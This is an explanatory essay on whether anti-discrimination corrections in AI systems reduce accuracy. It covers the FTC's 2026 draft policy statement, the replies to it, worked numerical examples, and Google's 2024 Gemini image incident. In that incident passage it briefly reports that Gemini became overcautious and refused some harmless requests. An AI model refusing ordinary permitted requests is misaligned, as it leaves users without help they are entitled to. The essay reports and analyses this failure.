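A correction may be direct discrimination if it treats applicants differently because of their group. Since 1991, American federal law has explicitly prohibited employers from adjusting scores on employment tests, or using different cut-offs, on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against the city of New Haven, which had discarded the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates had done much better than Black ones. This was unlawful because the city lacked strong evidence that using the results would have made it liable for disparate impact.

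EU law allows slightly more positive action. If women are under-represented, an employer may in some circumstances prefer a woman to an equally qualified man, but the preference must not be automatic.

Instructions and redaction carry little of this risk, because the employer applies the same rule to every applicant. Internal editing is harder to classify. Researchers need examples labelled by race to find the direction, but the system then moves every applicant to the same midpoint without anyone having to record their race. An applicant could object that the size of the shift depends on the race the model has inferred, but the edit still resembles deleting a name more than adding points to a score.

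The adjustment in Causally Fair Generation would be much riskier if an employer applied it to real people. The adjustment preserves each person's rank within their group. Suppose the typical male applicant has ten years of experience and the typical female applicant has seven. A woman with seven years would be treated as if she had ten, but a man with seven would still be treated as having seven. He could argue that he lost the job to someone with the same experience because of his sex. This problem doesn't arise when the method is used to generate text about invented people, since none of them is applying for a job.

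An employer is safer using group membership only to measure a gap between groups, within the EU's limits on sensitive data, and then dropping any unjustified requirement for everyone.

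## Does preventing discrimination make outputs less accurate?

Every method of reducing discrimination changes what a system generates. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) argues that some of these changes make outputs less accurate, and that a company that hides them may be deceiving its customers. State attorneys general and civil rights groups reply that removing bias can make systems more accurate. Either can be right, depending on the case. Stopping a system from reacting to an applicant's name usually improves its decisions, while selecting equal shares of groups with different base rates can make them worse. Some questions can be answered truthfully only by distinguishing between groups, and discrimination law rarely forbids such answers.

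### The FTC's argument

The FTC published a draft of its *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) on 7 July. An executive order of December 2025 had directed the agency to explain how federal law overrides state laws that "require alterations of the truthful outputs of AI models", according to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026).

The argument starts from Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits business practices likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to their decisions. According to the trade news site PPC Land (2026), the FTC cites Anthropic's description of Claude as "safe, accurate, and secure", xAI's description of Grok as a "truth-seeking AI companion", and a figure that users accept over 90% of answers without checking them. The FTC concludes that people reasonably expect the most accurate answer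 the system can give. If a company secretly trains the system to pursue another goal, the product no longer matches the promise. The law firm Steptoe quotes the draft's main example, a developer that distorts factual answers to correct what it considers "historical injustices".

The company's motive makes no difference, so obeying a state law would be no defence. The FTC gives the example of Colorado's AI act, which it thinks could push developers to distort accurate outputs to avoid liability for uneven results between groups. Colorado had already replaced the act, but the FTC says the new version "poses many of the same concerns". The FTC argues that federal law overrides a state law to the extent that the state law forces a company to deceive its customers.

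According to the FTC, hallucinations do not "in and of themselves" violate Section 5, because they result from technical limits and not from a decision to pursue another goal. A company that deliberately falsifies a single answer may therefore have deceived someone, even though a company whose chatbot gets one question in eight wrong may not have. This is reasonable for a rule about deception, because deception depends on what the company promised. But developers also decide how readily a model guesses, and rewarding guesses in post-training is a design choice that produces more false statements. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office (2026), writing with 20 other attorneys general, warns the FTC against a sweeping exemption because developers may become able to prevent hallucinations through design.

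A company can still pursue goals other than accuracy if it tells users prominently enough, but a sentence in the terms of service is not enough. According to the law firm Spencer Fane, the FTC also accepts that systems have to balance accuracy against goals such as brevity, and that users sometimes ask for fiction.

Comments closed on 31 July 2026, and the FTC does not seem to have issued a final version. Even a final statement would not bind the courts. BCLP (2026), another law firm, says policy statements are normally the least binding guidance an agency can give. To enforce its theory, the FTC would have to persuade a court in a case against a particular company.

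### The replies

The attorneys general agree that AI companies should be held responsible for what they advertise, but they object to the assumption that outputs are neutral until somebody interferes. Developers choose the training data and shape the model's behaviour in post-training. Many also try to stop their models from helping people build weapons of mass destruction, and the attorneys general argue that this does not make the models less accurate. They add that customers expect a product to comply with the law. The privacy group EPIC (2026) goes further, arguing that a company is more likely to deceive its customers by breaking state AI laws than by following them.

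Three digital rights groups, Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026), argue that there is no unaltered model to return to, because post-training always requires people to decide which answers are better. The groups consider accuracy a clear concept for medical diagnosis systems, a vaguer one for systems that evaluate job applications, and an incoherent one for a language model's behaviour as a whole.

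They accept, however, that individual facts in an answer can be right or wrong, so their objection does not defeat the FTC's narrowest example. If a developer trains a model to give a false date for a massacre because the true one is politically awkward, the date is wrong whether or not a neutral model exists. Their objection is stronger against the FTC's broader suspicion of any undisclosed goal. When a model summarizes the arguments about immigration, for instance, nobody can identify the more accurate answer it would have given without steering.

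The groups also object that the FTC would be judging speech. They imagine an agency ordering newspapers either to change their editorial practices or to carry a prominent notice that they put ideology before accuracy. A future FTC could use the same power against answers about climate science or vaccines. Even the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that shares the FTC's concern about state laws and free speech, urges the agency to use Section 5 with restraint.

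The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU, 2026) agrees that the US Constitution protects many of a developer's choices about what a chatbot writes. But it treats a decision about whom to hire or lend to as conduct, which the law can regulate without restricting truthful speech. This distinction reveals a gap in the FTC's argument, because the FTC's example of a false answer about history concerns speech, while Colorado's act concerned decisions about people.

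The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law (2026) points out that the FTC cites no case in which a company deceived a user by trying to comply with a civil rights law. The FTC's opponents also generalise. Odette Williamson argues in the National Consumer Law Center's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* that removing bias makes systems "more accurate, not less", but whether it does depends on what the system was getting wrong.

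### When the system reacts to something irrelevant

Suppose an employer's system marks down applicants named Fatima. Let Y = 1 if an applicant is qualified, and let x be everything in the application except the name. If the name adds no information about the person's ability, then:

P(Y = 1 | x, name) = P(Y = 1 | x)

The most accurate possible rule therefore ignores the name. To see what the penalty costs, suppose 1,000 applicants are named Emily and 1,000 are named Fatima, and that half of each group are qualified:

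| | Emily | Fatima, with penalty | Fatima, without penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified and selected | 400 of 500 | 300 of 500 | 400 of 500 |
| Unqualified and rejected | 400 of 500 | 440 of 500 | 400 of 500 |
| Correct decisions | 80% | 74% | 80% |

The penalty keeps out 40 more unqualified applicants but also 100 more qualified ones. Removing it raises overall accuracy from 77% to 80%. With a very low cut-off, a penalty could improve accuracy by accident, but the employer would do better to raise the cut-off for everyone.

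Paired tests give an idea of how many errors occur when a model treats two applicants inconsistently. In the audit by Gao and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B gave the two applicants different decisions in 15.2% of pairs. If only one decision is right for both, the model was wrong about one applicant in each of these pairs, so at least 7.6% of all its decisions were wrong. A consistent model would be either right about both applicants or wrong about both, so consistency improves accuracy only if the model makes the right decision in more than half of these pairs.

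The attorneys general cite a company that paid $365,000 to settle a federal lawsuit over software that automatically rejected applicants above a certain age. A rule like that rejects good applicants along with bad ones. The attorneys general also cite a genetic tool that predicts disease less accurately for non-white patients because its large training dataset came mostly from one racial group. More data from other groups should both improve the predictions and narrow the accuracy gap.

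The ACLU recalls that the FTC enforced a law on accuracy against RealPage, whose tenant-screening tool wrongly linked some people to criminal records. If people in one ethnic group share surnames more often, that group will also suffer more wrong matches. Better matching will then reduce both the false statements about people and the disparity between groups.

In cases like these, the duties to be accurate and not to discriminate support each other. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law fears that the FTC's theory would make it deceptive to repair a system that accepts white tenants and rejects similar Black tenants. That seems to overstate the theory, because the FTC objects to steering outputs away from accuracy, and this repair makes the system more accurate.

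It isn't always obvious which signals are irrelevant. The ACLU also describes a LinkedIn algorithm that promoted men over women because men looked for jobs more aggressively. This behaviour is a poor guide to who would do the job best, but it may help to predict who will apply. A company therefore has to decide whether it is trying to predict applications or ability before it can say whether a correction reduces accuracy.

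### When base rates differ

If two groups differ in the share of their members who are qualified, the FTC has a better case. Take two groups of equal size and a system that knows exactly who is qualified. If the employer requires it to select the same share of each group, its error rate will be at least half the difference between the base rates:

minimum error rate = |p<sub>A</sub> − p<sub>B</sub>| ÷ 2

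With base rates of 50% and 20%, the minimum error rate is 15%, so a perfect system's accuracy falls to 85%. Selecting the same share of each group, anywhere between 20% and 50%, gives the same total error and only moves errors from one group to the other. With base rates of 22% and 20%, the minimum error rate is 1%.

A system that is already wrong about many applicants has less accuracy to lose. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law doubts that software can reliably predict people's behaviour. If it can't, requiring equal selection rates may reduce accuracy only slightly, but the employer also has little reason to use the software.

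Preventing discrimination can conflict with accuracy, but American law seldom forces an employer to choose between them, since it allows a justified test to have unequal results and forbids separate cut-offs for different races. An employer that fears a lawsuit might still lower its standards until the results look equal. This is the FTC's most plausible concern, but such an employer would be overreacting to discrimination law, and clearer guidance on what counts as a justified test would address the problem more directly than a threat of prosecution for deception.

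The calculation also assumes that the records correctly show who was qualified. Suppose a company tests two systems on the records of 1,000 past employees from group B. Of these, 300 did the job well, but prejudiced managers gave poor ratings to 100 of those 300, so the records show only 200 good employees. The first system reproduces the ratings exactly and scores 100%, although it is wrong about 100 people. The second correctly identifies all 300 but scores 90%, because the records count 100 of its correct answers as errors. Replacing the first system with the second would appear to reduce accuracy, even though it would remove every error. A provider that had to declare its system's accuracy under Article 15 of the EU AI Act would therefore report a lower figure after the change, unless it also corrected the test.

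Criminal records raise the same problem. A system trained to predict arrests may predict them accurately, but if the police patrol one neighbourhood more heavily, they will arrest more of its residents for the same behaviour. The system will then predict crime less accurately than it predicts arrests.

However, a gap between groups does not prove that the records are biased. The company needs independent evidence, such as sales figures or a work sample that examiners mark without seeing names. If that evidence shows bias, correcting the records serves both duties. If the company instead assumes that the groups are equally qualified and adjusts the results to match, it may introduce the kind of distortion the FTC describes. When the base rates actually differ, accuracy and equal selection rates conflict, and the conflict grows with the difference.

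### When the true answer depends on the group

Some facts differ between groups. The American military draft applies to men but not to women, so a chatbot that gives both the same answer about the draft is wrong about one of them. Wang and colleagues use this example in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, where they define difference awareness as the ability to distinguish between groups when the situation calls for it.

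They separate descriptive questions, about facts such as what the law requires, from normative questions, about values, such as which of two assumptions about people would be more harmful. Only the descriptive questions directly test whether a model gives true answers. Each set mixes questions that call for different treatment with questions that call for equal treatment, so a model cannot do well by always choosing the same one. They tested ten models. GPT-4o and Gemma-2 9B did almost perfectly on existing fairness tests but much worse on the new questions.

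Wang and colleagues use two scores. One is the share of the questions calling for different treatment that the model answers correctly. The other is how often the model is right to distinguish between groups when it does so. Both are needed because a correction can improve one and damage the other. Suppose a model correctly distinguishes between groups in 600 of 1,000 questions that call for it, and wrongly does so in 200 of 1,000 that don't. An instruction to avoid bias reduces these numbers to 400 and 100:

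| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Needed distinctions that the model makes | 60% | 40% |
| Distinctions made that are right | 75% | 80% |
| All answers that are right | 70% | 65% |

A test that measured only unjustified distinctions would show an improvement, because these fell by half, even though the model's answers became less accurate overall. These numbers are invented, but Wang and colleagues sometimes saw a similar loss of needed distinctions when they asked models to correct their own bias.

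The best-known failure of this kind led Google to suspend Gemini's generation of images of people in February 2024, three weeks after introducing the feature. Users who asked for German soldiers of 1943 had received pictures of Black and Asian people in German uniforms, and other pictures showed American founding fathers who were not white. Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice president at Google, explained that the company had tuned the system to show a range of people but had not accounted for requests where a range was clearly wrong. The system had also become too cautious and refused some harmless requests.

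Google's aim was reasonable for requests that don't specify race, such as a picture of a doctor. A system that always draws a white man in response gives a misleading impression of the profession. But historical facts limit what an accurate picture of a German soldier in 1943 can show, and Google applied the same correction to both kinds of request. It restored images of people for some paying users in August 2024 with a newer image model.

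The episode is probably the closest real example of the hidden steering that the FTC describes. President Trump's 2025 order on government purchases of AI refers to a model that changed the race or sex of popes, founding fathers and Vikings. But no discrimination law had required Google to generate false pictures of history, since a correct picture of a German soldier does not deny anyone a job, a loan or a service. Discrimination law also does not require a chatbot to tell women that the draft applies to them. The duty not to discriminate usually does not apply to general factual answers, so it does not conflict with the duty to be accurate.

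An accurate answer can satisfy both the accuracy and non-discrimination requirements when the answer is itself part of a service. For example, if a government's benefits chatbot refuses to explain a rule about maternity pay because the rule mentions women, it withholds correct information and may also disadvantage the women who need it.

Disclosure would reveal some hidden corrections. The FTC would require prominent notices about a system's goals, while Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation prefer factual disclosures, such as publishing the system prompt. A published prompt would reveal an instruction to diversify every picture, but not a preference that the developer had trained into the model. To find a trained preference, a tester has to request both a picture of a doctor, without further description, and a picture of a soldier from 1943.
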